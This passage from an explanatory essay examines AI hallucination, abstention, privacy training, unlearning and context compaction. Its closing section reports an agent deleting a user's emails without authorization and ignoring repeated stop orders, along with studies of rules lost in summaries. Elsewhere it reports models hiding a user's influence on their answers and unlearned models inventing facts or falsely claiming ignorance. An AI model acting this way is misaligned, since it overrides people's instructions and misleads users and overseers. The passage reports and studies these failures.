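(Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their own formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right should then abstain, because it would lose points on average, while a model with a 90% chance should answer:

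0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6

At exactly 75% confidence, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Under this rule the cautious model in the example still scores 700, while the guessing model drops to −80.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 points and a mistake loses 0.85. According to the paper, such a rule rewards a model for acting on its chance of being right but does not ensure that it can estimate that chance.

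Simply telling a model the rule may achieve little. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference, so the models were responding to the wording of the instruction and hardly at all to the penalty for a mistake.

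Without the extra line, all 12 would have scored better at a threshold of 0.75 by never answering. According to Moon, a later study by Kalai's group found that four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they too scored below a model that always abstains.

This is evidence against relying on the prompt alone. Kalai and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal, which is to change the main tests so that developers have a reason to train models to abstain. In the training experiments that Moon reviews, models trained with varying thresholds or penalties in the prompt reacted to them weakly or not at all, while models trained for one fixed penalty did better.

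### A memory too small to tell true from false

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) derive false statements from limited storage, whereas neither the bound nor the grading argument depends on a model losing anything it has read. They made the task as easy as they could. The model sees every true statement during training, everything else counts as false, and the model only has to recognize which statements were true. The facts are random, like phone numbers, so the model has to memorize them and can't rely on patterns.

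A doorkeeper might have a list of valid 13-digit ticket numbers but only enough room to write down a short code calculated from each. The doorkeeper calculates the code of every ticket presented and accepts those whose codes are written down. All valid tickets pass, but so does any forgery whose code happens to match. Longer codes let in fewer forgeries but take up more room.

Guo and Li proved that a similar trade-off governs any system of this kind, however it stores its facts. If false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and q is the share of false statements that the system accepts with the same confidence as true ones, the least memory it can manage with is:

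bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

With 10 bits per fact, about one false statement in 1,000 passes as true, compared with one in four at 2 bits. These bits store only the facts in question, and a model also needs its weights for grammar, reasoning and everything else.

Guo and Li showed how a model can best use limited memory if it has to give each statement a probability and incurs the standard training penalty for misplaced confidence. The best strategy gives all true statements the same high confidence, most false statements a confidence of zero, and the remaining false statements exactly the same confidence as the true ones. This uses the space better than dropping some facts entirely or becoming unsure about all of them. Raising the threshold for an answer then doesn't help, because any threshold that excludes these false statements also excludes every fact.

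The result resembles the word-list experiments, in which people accepted the missing word *sleep* about as often as words they had heard. But *sleep* was related to the words on the list, whereas the false statements in Guo and Li's theory are accepted more or less at random.

A system can accept fewer falsehoods with the same memory if its designers allow it from the start to reject some true statements. By Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions, a system with 2 bits per fact can recognize every fact while accepting 25% of falsehoods. If it only has to recognize half the facts, it can accept as few as about 1.6% of falsehoods. Guo and Li stress that no threshold can beat this trade-off, and that the memory needed to accept no falsehoods grows without limit as the number of possible statements grows.

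Their experiments broadly matched the theory. They trained very small networks to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters, and further trained a model with 2 billion weights on 10,000 random numbers or real book numbers. The small networks gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones, and both kinds of model needed only about 12% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum. But the models only judged strings, which is much simpler than writing an answer, and few facts people ask about are as patternless as a random number.

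### What private training did to facts

Differential privacy gives a more realistic test because it makes a model learn less from each document. Ramesh and colleagues measured what a model trained this way wrote.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science published since 2020, too late for GPT-J to have seen them. They then gave the model each title and had it write the article. Software split the result into single claims, and another language model checked each claim against the real article. The table shows the average share of claims that the real article supported. A smaller privacy budget means stricter privacy.

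| GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with a budget of 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with a budget of 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |

Private training lowered the scores on both subjects. Most of the differences were statistically significant, but the one between no privacy and a budget of 16 on AI articles was not significant in a topic-by-topic comparison. The last row shows that with a budget of 8, the model scored no higher on the AI articles than it had before training on them. It did not lose older knowledge, though, as all versions scored about 30% on Wikipedia articles from the original training.

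Ramesh and colleagues conclude that private models actively generate false content in place of what they failed to learn. Their figures on length allow a closer look. On AI articles, the model trained without privacy made about 11.1 claims per article, and the model with a budget of 8 made about 10.2. Multiplying by the scores in the table gives only a rough estimate, but the result is striking:

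Without privacy: 11.1 × 37.7% ≈ 4.2 supported claims, and 6.9 unsupported

With a budget of 8: 10.2 × 31.6% ≈ 3.2 supported claims, and 7.0 unsupported

By this estimate, private training reduced the number of true claims by about one per article and barely changed the number of unsupported claims. Readers are worse off because a larger share of each article is wrong. But the model wrote about seven unsupported claims per article even without private training.

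Human raters found a similar difference. Five computer science students judged claims from 30 AI-written articles, comparing the model trained without privacy to the one with a privacy budget of 16. For half of the articles, the automatic check had scored both models at 50% or more. On these, ratings for truth averaged 0.51 out of 1 without privacy and 0.43 with it, and ratings for support in the real article averaged 0.54 and 0.32. On the lower-scoring articles, truth was about equal (0.18 and 0.17), but support fell from 0.19 to 0.09. The raters agreed with each other fairly well but often disagreed with the automatic check, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the difference.

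The private models also repeated their inventions. When prompted with "AlphaEvolve", the name of a Google DeepMind system for finding algorithms, they described a video game. One version called it a first-person shooter, and another named its developer as Black Hole Interactive. The model trained without privacy correctly described AlphaEvolve as an AI model but got its purpose wrong. A video game is a reasonable guess from the name alone, just as one of Bartlett's subjects guessed that "Ghosts" was the name of a clan. The private models' text was often smoother by a standard measure, so readers could not rely on fluency to spot the errors.

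### A flatter spread of guesses

Ramesh and colleagues also examined how the noise added in private training changes a model's predictions. They counted how many candidate words it took to make up 90% of the probability for the next token. The count was higher for private models, which means they spread probability over more alternatives.

Raising the randomness setting of an ordinary model also spreads probability out, but it keeps the candidate words in the same order, while noise in training can change that order. On articles from GPT-J's original training, the leading candidates of the private and ordinary models overlapped by about 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the new articles, the overlap was about 0.62, and private training lowered the share of supported claims only on these articles. A flatter spread probably does little harm as long as the right word stays near the top, though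 the experiment doesn't prove this.

The effect was clearer in a small artificial world with 25,000 possible statements about who ate what and where, of which 2,000 were true. A very simple model learned from 200 examples, and the more privacy noise the researchers added, the more often it produced false statements. Miao and Kearns had reduced falsehoods by miscalibrating a model so that it gave more probability to facts it had learned. Privacy noise also miscalibrates a model, but it moves some of the probability towards things that never happened.

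*PEARL* (Joo, Koh and Jung, 2026) studied privacy noise added later, while a model answers questions using retrieved documents. According to Ramesh and colleagues, *PEARL* also found more hallucinations and traced them to conflict between the documents and what the model had learned in training.

### Privacy from the start of training

The damage was greater in VaultGemma, which was trained entirely under a privacy budget of 2. Ramesh and colleagues compared it with four ordinary models on the same task.

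| Model | Science articles | AI articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | 39.5% | 43.2% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 50.4% | 51.9% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 50.3% | 49.4% | 28.7% |
| The first Gemma (2 billion) | 51.4% | 49.6% | 29.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion, from 2019) | 39.1% | 27.7% | 17.6% |

None of these is a perfect comparison. Gemma 3 is the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different text, while Gemma 2 was trained on the same mixture of text but is twice as large. Both did much better than VaultGemma, so private training probably explains most of the gap. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which is too old to have been trained on any of them. On AI it did far better than GPT-2 XL, so private training did not completely stop it from learning new facts.

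In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must appear in training for a model to learn it with privacy protections in place. They invented facts about places such as Zephyria and Kaldor and trained GPT-2, a small older model, on them for 15 rounds. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per round. They counted a fact as learned if the model assigned the right answer a probability of at least 0.5.

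Without privacy protection, seeing a fact once per round was enough for the model to learn it. With a privacy budget of 30, the model needed 60 repetitions per round, or 900 in all. With a budget of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts. For a budget of 1,311, Ramesh and colleagues give the threshold as 30 repetitions in one sentence and 7 in another. The second sentence also gives 30 for a version of GPT-2 with no earlier training, so the first may have mixed up the two versions. At either threshold, the noise made learning harder, even though a budget of 1,311 guarantees practically no privacy.

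These thresholds shouldn't be applied to large models. The experiment had only five facts at each frequency, and the model updated its weights on about 64 examples at a time. VaultGemma used about 500,000 at a time, which makes the noise much smaller relative to what the examples have in common, and it learned many facts with a privacy budget of 2. The stricter the privacy, the more often a model must see a fact before it can repeat it, and this general pattern is more reliable than the specific thresholds.

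### Forgetting or answering anyway

Suppose a clinic's AI assistant has lost the note that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and her doctor asks whether she has any allergies. If the assistant says it has no record either way, the doctor can ask the patient. But if it says she has none, the doctor may prescribe penicillin.

Much of the evidence fits the view that the harm comes from answering despite a gap in memory. Kalai and Vempala's bound applies even to models that forget nothing, and common tests reward guessing whatever caused the gap. GPT-J wrote about seven unsupported claims per article with or without privacy, but nobody had trained these versions to say that they didn't know, and the task was to write a whole article from a title. Ramesh and colleagues did not test training models to abstain, though they expect it could reduce the problem they found but not remove it. Their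 models had at most 6 billion weights, so much larger ones might behave differently.

But the two causes cannot be fully separated. In Guo and Li's theory, a model with too little memory cannot tell some falsehoods from facts, so it cannot abstain on exactly the right questions. Similarly, in fuzzy-trace theory, people need the verbatim trace to reject a false word. A developer can make the model more cautious, but it will then withhold some answers it could have got right. The models that Moon pushed into abstaining 91% of the time could answer between 35% and 61% of the questions correctly when they had to answer.

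Some philosophers think a fair account of confabulation must count its benefits as well as the false beliefs. For a person who has lost much of their memory, a partly invented life story can preserve a sense of who they are and let them keep talking with other people.

The main defence of gap-filling in AI systems is that it is useful. Kalai and Vempala point out that a phone's keyboard should suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", although it has no information about what anyone had for lunch. The ability to produce likely continuations also lets a model write fiction or propose a wording for the missing part of a damaged inscription. In these cases people either don't need the result to be true or know that they have to check it. The defence does not apply when a doctor asks about a patient's allergies and expects the answer to come from a record.

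## Whether a model can tell what it remembers from what it fills in

A doctor could work with an assistant that sometimes guesses at a patient's allergies if it marked its guesses. Even people can often judge fairly well how far to trust their own memories. The case against forgetting is too pessimistic in assuming that an assistant couldn't mark its guesses because neither it nor its users can tell which parts of an answer it filled in.

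### Confidence in people

Someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may still be sure of recognizing it in a list. Psychologists have studied this "feeling of knowing" since the 1960s. According to *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), people who fail to recall something search longer before giving up if the feeling is strong. The psychologist Asher Koriat proposed that people infer the feeling from whatever comes to mind rather than reading it directly from memory. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this account. The feeling also depends on how familiar the question seems, so a familiar question can make people feel that they know an answer they never learned.

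Eyewitnesses provide the best evidence on how confidence relates to accuracy. Many American courts came to treat a witness's confidence as nearly worthless, which Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, considered a mistake. They reanalyzed experiments in which people watched a staged crime and then tried to pick the culprit from a lineup of photographs. Across 15 experiments, witnesses who picked the suspect with a confidence of 0 to 20 out of 100 were right 63.7% of the time. Those with a confidence of 90 to 100 were right 97.1% of the time. Guessing would typically have given 50%, because about half of the lineups contained the culprit. (Real lineups may contain the culprit less often, which would lower all these figures.)

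The percentages leave out witnesses who picked one of the other people in the lineup, since the police already know those people are innocent. In one of the experiments, counting such picks as errors gives accuracy of 26.6% at the lowest confidence and 84.9% at the highest. High confidence is then a weaker sign of accuracy, but it still separates good memories from bad ones.

This holds for a witness's first attempt, in a fair lineup, when nobody hints at the answer and someone records the witness's confidence immediately. In one experiment with an unfair lineup, the innocent suspect's picture was an edited photograph of the culprit, and highly confident witnesses were right only about 70% of the time. (Not every departure from good conditions does such damage, as Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) point out in a commentary.)

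Confidence can also grow after the event. When Jennifer Thompson first saw Ronald Cotton's photograph, she hesitated for nearly five minutes before identifying him as her rapist with the words "I think this is the guy". The police confirmed her choice, she became more and more certain, and in 1985 she told a court she was sure. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Wixted and Wells note that in most cases where DNA evidence later cleared a misidentified prisoner, the witness had been unsure at first.

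People therefore have a usable signal of how good a memory is, but it becomes much less useful once outside information has mixed with the memory. The lineup experiments also tested only face recognition, so they don't show that Bartlett's subjects could have marked which lines of the ghost story they had made up.

### A familiar name

The best-known evidence of a similar signal in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They built an approximate copy of it out of "features", components that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They used the copy to work out which features led to an answer, then checked this by strengthening or weakening those features in the real model.

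When researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. The researchers traced this response to a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default whenever a user asks Claude something. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features that respond to well-known names suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude said "Basketball". The researchers then switched on the well-known-name features while asking about Batkin, and Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

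The default seems to come from the later stages of training. When the researchers removed the chat format and gave the model only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball".

The mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some of the features for known names were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude eventually declined to answer. It also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, without any intervention. The error about Karpathy closely resembles the false feeling of knowing that a familiar question can give a person.

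A system that forgot as people do would probably make this error more often. If it kept the gist of what it learned longer than the details, it would still recognize many names after losing the facts that go with them.

Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had to make very large changes to the features to get these effects, and switching on the features for unknown names did not stop Claude from answering a question about Michael Jordan. They have probably found only part of the mechanism.

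In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Before a model wrote anything, they measured how much more strongly it favored starting an answer than starting a reply like "I don't know". This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones, with model averages ranging from 11% to 41%. The components that favored answering acted early in the model's computation, while those that favored abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

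Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small program to decide from the activity of these components whether the model should answer. The program decided correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default, so the models contained more information about their own limits than they used. But the unanswerable questions in the study were ones whose answers nobody knows or the supplied text lacked, and a model might detect a forgotten fact less easily.

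### Asking ten times

Most users can't inspect a model's internal components, but they can ask a question more than once. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and the disagreement alone was good evidence that it was guessing. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a test called semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers disagree in meaning. According to *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), the test detects hallucinations well across different tasks and works on new prompts.

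Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a little-known novelist was born. A second model groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. "Leeds" and "She was born in Leeds" therefore count as the same answer. If p is the share of answers in each group, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

If six answers mean Leeds, three mean York and one means Hull, the calculation is:

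−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The score would be 0 if all ten answers meant Leeds, and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if they named ten different towns. Grouping by meaning matters because ten differently worded answers can all mean Leeds, and a test that compared only wording would give them the maximum score of 2.30. A developer can have the system warn the user or abstain whenever the score exceeds a set limit.

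A semantic entropy of 0 shows only that a model repeats itself. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples and in its most likely answer. They used AUROC, which measures how often a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated errors. It could do worse than guessing because samples always agree on a repeated error but sometimes disagree when the answer is right.

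Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from answer to answer, but about as many that repeated. Semantic entropy may therefore miss a growing share of mistakes as models improve.

A second model can help detect errors that a model keeps repeating. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error every time. Tan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's internal states to spot its wrong answers. On repeated errors, these classifiers scored between 0.75 and 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same collection. Adding the internal states of a second model that had read the answer raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.93.

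A model may repeat some errors because it remembers something false, not because its memory has gaps. Tan and colleagues suggest that models may learn common misconceptions from their training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reported a score of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on questions about such misconceptions. But Guo and Li's theory predicts that a model with too little memory will also accept some falsehoods as confidently as facts, and repeated sampling might not expose those either. Tan and colleagues did not determine how many of the errors had each cause.

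Developers can also train a model to decline to answer when it is uncertain. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) did this using the probability that a model assigned to its own answer. In six open models with up to 8 billion weights, this worked about as well as training on answers already marked right or wrong. The paper tested the method only on short factual questions in English.

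### What models report about their own memory

The simplest check is to ask the model. It can claim that it knows a fact, that it can recite a text, or that it got an answer from a particular source. It may be reliable about one of these and not the others.

Fu and colleagues asked seven open models whether they could answer each of a set of factual questions correctly, then checked their answers. On the same scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1, the models' judgments scored between 0.52 and 0.82, and the largest model did best. After the researchers taught the models new facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at judging which ones they could answer. Qwen2.5 3B improved from 39% to 51% correct, while its judgment score fell from 0.74 to 0.52.

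When Fu and colleagues taught models new facts, some models denied knowing answers they had just learned, while larger ones tended to claim answers they didn't have. Additional training in judging what they knew corrected most of these errors, and the models kept most of the new knowledge. The study didn't remove any facts, but doing so might also leave a model with an outdated idea of what it knows.

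Other tests have found errors in both directions. The review *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes models as mostly overconfident and cites evidence that, unlike people, they struggle to adjust their confidence after seeing how they did. Models can also have an answer and fail to produce it. For 7.2% of questions in *Inside-Out* (2025), the model fully knew the answer by the researchers' internal measure but never gave it in 1,000 attempts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares such cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. A model that says "I don't know" in this state is wrong about what its weights contain, though it may be right that it can't answer.

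*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) gives a more encouraging result. It tested whether models could recall all of a particular person's diary entries and no others. A model that didn't know how many entries it had learned would stop too early or invent extra ones. Once they were large enough, all the models tested showed that they knew how much they had learned.

There is much less evidence on whether models know which texts they can recite. In the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, the longest near-exact passage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* ranged from 821 words for GPT-4.1 to 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini would have been wrong to tell a user that it had none of the book's text stored, but the experiments measured how much the models could recite, not what they said about it. A refusal such as "I can't reproduce that book" may also describe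 a rule rather than deny that the text is stored.

A model may reproduce some passages only after a long cue, or once in a thousand tries, so "Can you recite this?" doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer. A fair test could ask a model to predict which passages it can continue word for word, and include similar passages it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues already compare seen and unseen passages to measure memorization itself.

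A narrower test is whether a model can tell which exact words it has just read. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) used word lists like those of Roediger and McDermott to test four models that combine attention, which lets a model look back at each earlier word, with recurrence, which carries forward a running summary of limited size. Using recurrence alone, the models wrongly identified a related word as having been on the list 45%, 87%, 89% and 99% of the time. Three of the four made this mistake with unrelated words at most 10% of the time, so their errors came mainly from the association between words.

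This is the clearest sign that a lossy memory can lead a model to make the human error of accepting *sleep* after reading *bed* and *rest*. But these models normally also use attention, so removing it may exaggerate the problem.

The third claim is about where an answer came from. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models questions that each included an answer suggested by the user. Each model had to end its reply by naming any information it had relied on. They also asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in the four tries without it.

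Nine of the models acknowledged the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had influenced them. GPT-5.5 acknowledged it in 55% of these cases, but also credited it in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference. Averaging its accuracy on the two kinds of case gives:

(55% + 77%) ÷ 2 = 66%

This equals the highest score among the eleven models, and guessing would give 50%. If a user suggests a wrong answer, the model may therefore repeat it in what looks like independent confirmation, much as Thompson took the police's reaction as support for her memory.

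Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on their own answers, with the final statement corrected to say whether the information had affected the answer. The models' scores rose from between 49% and 80% to between 85% and 90%. Training a model to report the influence only in its reasoning did not help users, because its final answers still scored 50%.

Models may contain much of the information they need to report where an answer came from. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal states whether an answer came from memory or from the supplied text. It scored up to 0.96 out of 1. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a document and a question, then asked whether their answers came from the document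 or their own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document before asking about the source never changed what the models reported.

Afendulev and colleagues then replaced the intermediate results that a model had stored while processing the question and answer. The replacements came from a run with the same question and answer but a different document. The model's report then always matched the other run, so the models were drawing on a trace left from when they answered rather than checking the document again. The researchers included only runs where the original report was as expected, so their results don't show that such reports are generally accurate. The trace may also record which sources were available but not which one the model used.

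These three studies distinguish information in a model's context window from information it learned in training. They don't show that a model can identify which training document a fact came from. If a model attributes its knowledge of moonwort to a particular botany book, that attribution may be a guess even if its description of the fern is correct.

### What "I don't know" means after unlearning

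Unlearning makes a model's reports about itself harder to interpret, because developers may train it to say "I don't know" whether or not that is true. Suppose a developer has tried to remove a chatbot's knowledge of Mr. Marlow's epilepsy, and the chatbot now says it doesn't know about his health. The knowledge may be gone, or the developer may have taught the chatbot to deny having it. With some methods, the chatbot instead makes up another illness.

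Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared these outcomes in *Unlearners Can Lie*. They used nine existing methods to make models with 7 or 8 billion weights forget hazardous biology. They then asked the models open questions, repeated the ones a model had declined to answer, and gave multiple-choice tests to see whether the knowledge remained.

One method trained a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the material it was meant to forget. The model often did so, but it still answered many multiple-choice questions on the same material correctly. RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal states when the subject comes up, removed the knowledge more effectively, but the model almost never said it didn't know. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, it made up a description.

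Gradient ascent and related methods such as NPO damaged the models more broadly and could make them repeat meaningless symbols. On multiple-choice questions, these models often chose option E, "I don't know", but this didn't show that they were admitting ignorance, because they chose option E about as often when Gu and colleagues changed it to a sentence such as "I like the weather in California." With the options in random order, the model treated with NPO chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

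The table shows how often models declined to answer open questions about the forgotten material and how often they declined twice in a row.

| Model | Declined once | Declined twice |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then trained to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, a related method | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

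ReVa, the researchers' own addition, records a model's internal state when it declines a question because it lacks the knowledge, then trains it to enter that state when the forgotten subject comes up. The resulting refusals are more stable, but they show only that the model has learned to decline questions on a subject, not that it has checked its memory and found nothing. Its "I don't know" is true only if the earlier unlearning worked, and Gu and colleagues did not study in depth whether further training could bring the knowledge back.

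By one standard, a model is dishonest if it confidently reproduces what it should have forgotten, makes up a substitute, or says it doesn't know and then answers when asked again. This standard is useful for judging behavior, but it doesn't establish that a model is lying, which ordinarily requires an intention to deceive. A model that invents a description of the drug Vioxx may be confabulating, without any such intention.

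It is easier to say when the developer is being dishonest. A developer who knows the weights still hold Mr. Marlow's diagnosis, but trains the chatbot to say "I don't know", is deliberately telling users something false. If the developer also tells Mr. Marlow that the diagnosis is gone, Mr. Marlow has no reason to ask for a more thorough removal. But if the developer tested the removal carefully and missed a trace, the same reply is an honest mistake.

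RMU makes a model invent substitutes for forgotten facts as a side effect, while some other methods deliberately train a model to replace those facts with plausible alternatives. Gu and colleagues reject training models this way because an invented answer misleads users more than an admission of uncertainty.

If a developer can't be sure that the diagnosis is gone, it is more honest to have the chatbot say that it doesn't give out medical information about private individuals, which is true whether or not its weights contain any. If it says this about everyone, the refusal doesn't reveal that there is something to know about Mr. Marlow.

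## What AI agents lose when their history is summarized

A model's context window holds text word for word, but its size is limited. An agent that works for hours fills the window with its own commands, the files it has opened and the output of other programs, and most agents then replace this history with a summary. After that, the agent's memory of its earlier work is much more like a person's, because it keeps the gist but not the exact wording.

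### How compaction works

Developers call this replacement compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how most agents do it:

1. The software that runs the agent keeps count of the tokens in the context window and compares the count with a set limit, usually 90% to 95% of the window.
2. When the count reaches the limit, the software asks a model, normally the one doing the work, to summarize what has happened so far.
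3. The software discards the history and starts a fresh context with the developer's standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.
4. The agent carries on until the window fills again. The next summary then covers the new work and the previous summary.

To summarize its history, OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses a prompt that calls for a "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task" (an LLM is a large language model). The full prompt, reprinted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), also mentions constraints and user preferences. Most popular agents summarize in much the same way, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction, as this summarizing is called, can make the model less accurate.

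After a few rounds of summarization, the agent is reading a summary of a summary, like the later participants in Bartlett's serial reproduction experiments. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors can't be detected from the compacted context alone. The agent can reread files it saved to disk, but not remarks the user made only in conversation.

### An email agent in February 2026

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to a personal inbox. Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the personal inbox the agent began deleting emails. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which Yue writes "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent keeps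 issuing commands. Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent to shut it down.

Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction to wait. This is plausible, but some of the story remains unclear. Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and told another user that she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new orders to stop. Reports of the damage differ too. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central reported that it deleted hundreds of emails.

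When Yue asked afterwards, the agent said it remembered the instruction and had violated it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This is weak evidence that the instruction had survived summarization. Yue's question seems to have mentioned the order to wait, so the agent could have learned of it from the question, much as Loftus's subjects reported broken glass after being asked about cars that "smashed".

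Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the case under controlled conditions. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox to review and told it not to act until the user said so. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorize any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

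The rule survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was lost (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). This supports Yue's explanation, though it can't confirm what happened in Yue's own inbox.

Even when the user's next message repeated the rule, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions. This may be because a summary can change the task as well as drop a rule. In one session, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent that then reads "don't act until I tell you to" has two conflicting accounts of what the user wants.

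### Which instructions disappear

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 standing instructions in histories of about 100,000 tokens or more. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. Results varied widely with the model and the material. GPT-5.4 mini kept 98% of the instructions in one setting and 6.7% in another. Instructions were more likely to survive when the history was short or when the user had given them recently. Calling an instruction important also helped somewhat, raising survival from 24% to 38% in one set of tests.

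These were hard cases, because the user usually gave the instruction only once, at the start, and the researchers had made many of the histories long enough by joining separate conversations on similar topics. Salle and colleagues, at research institutes in Tübingen, used agents doing long, real tasks. The agents reproduced machine learning papers, rebuilt existing programs from scratch and trained small language models. The researchers varied the limit that triggers compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

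Task scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, even though GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest limit. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, did worse at the lowest limit on one of the three kinds of task, reproducing papers. It scored 0.38 there, compared with about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens or more.

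Compaction lost rules set by the user, a harm that does not show in the scores for the two larger models. The task of rebuilding a program came with three rules: the agent could not copy the original program, could not use the internet, and had to write an original implementation. These rules appeared only in the user's first message, so they lasted only if each summary repeated them. The request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

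Part of this rise probably comes from the mix of models. The two OpenAI models went through many more compactions than Claude did, so they dominate the later figures. Their summaries also omitted more of the three rules, with an average of 2.73 missing for GPT-5.3-Codex and 1.76 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.51 for Claude. However, a dropped rule is also unlikely to return in the next summary, because it is no longer in the context.

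Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent. A language model picked out 269 user instructions, and a check found 81% of them in the next summary. The summaries dropped only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A second model, used to verify the results, estimated a somewhat higher overall loss and found the same contrast.

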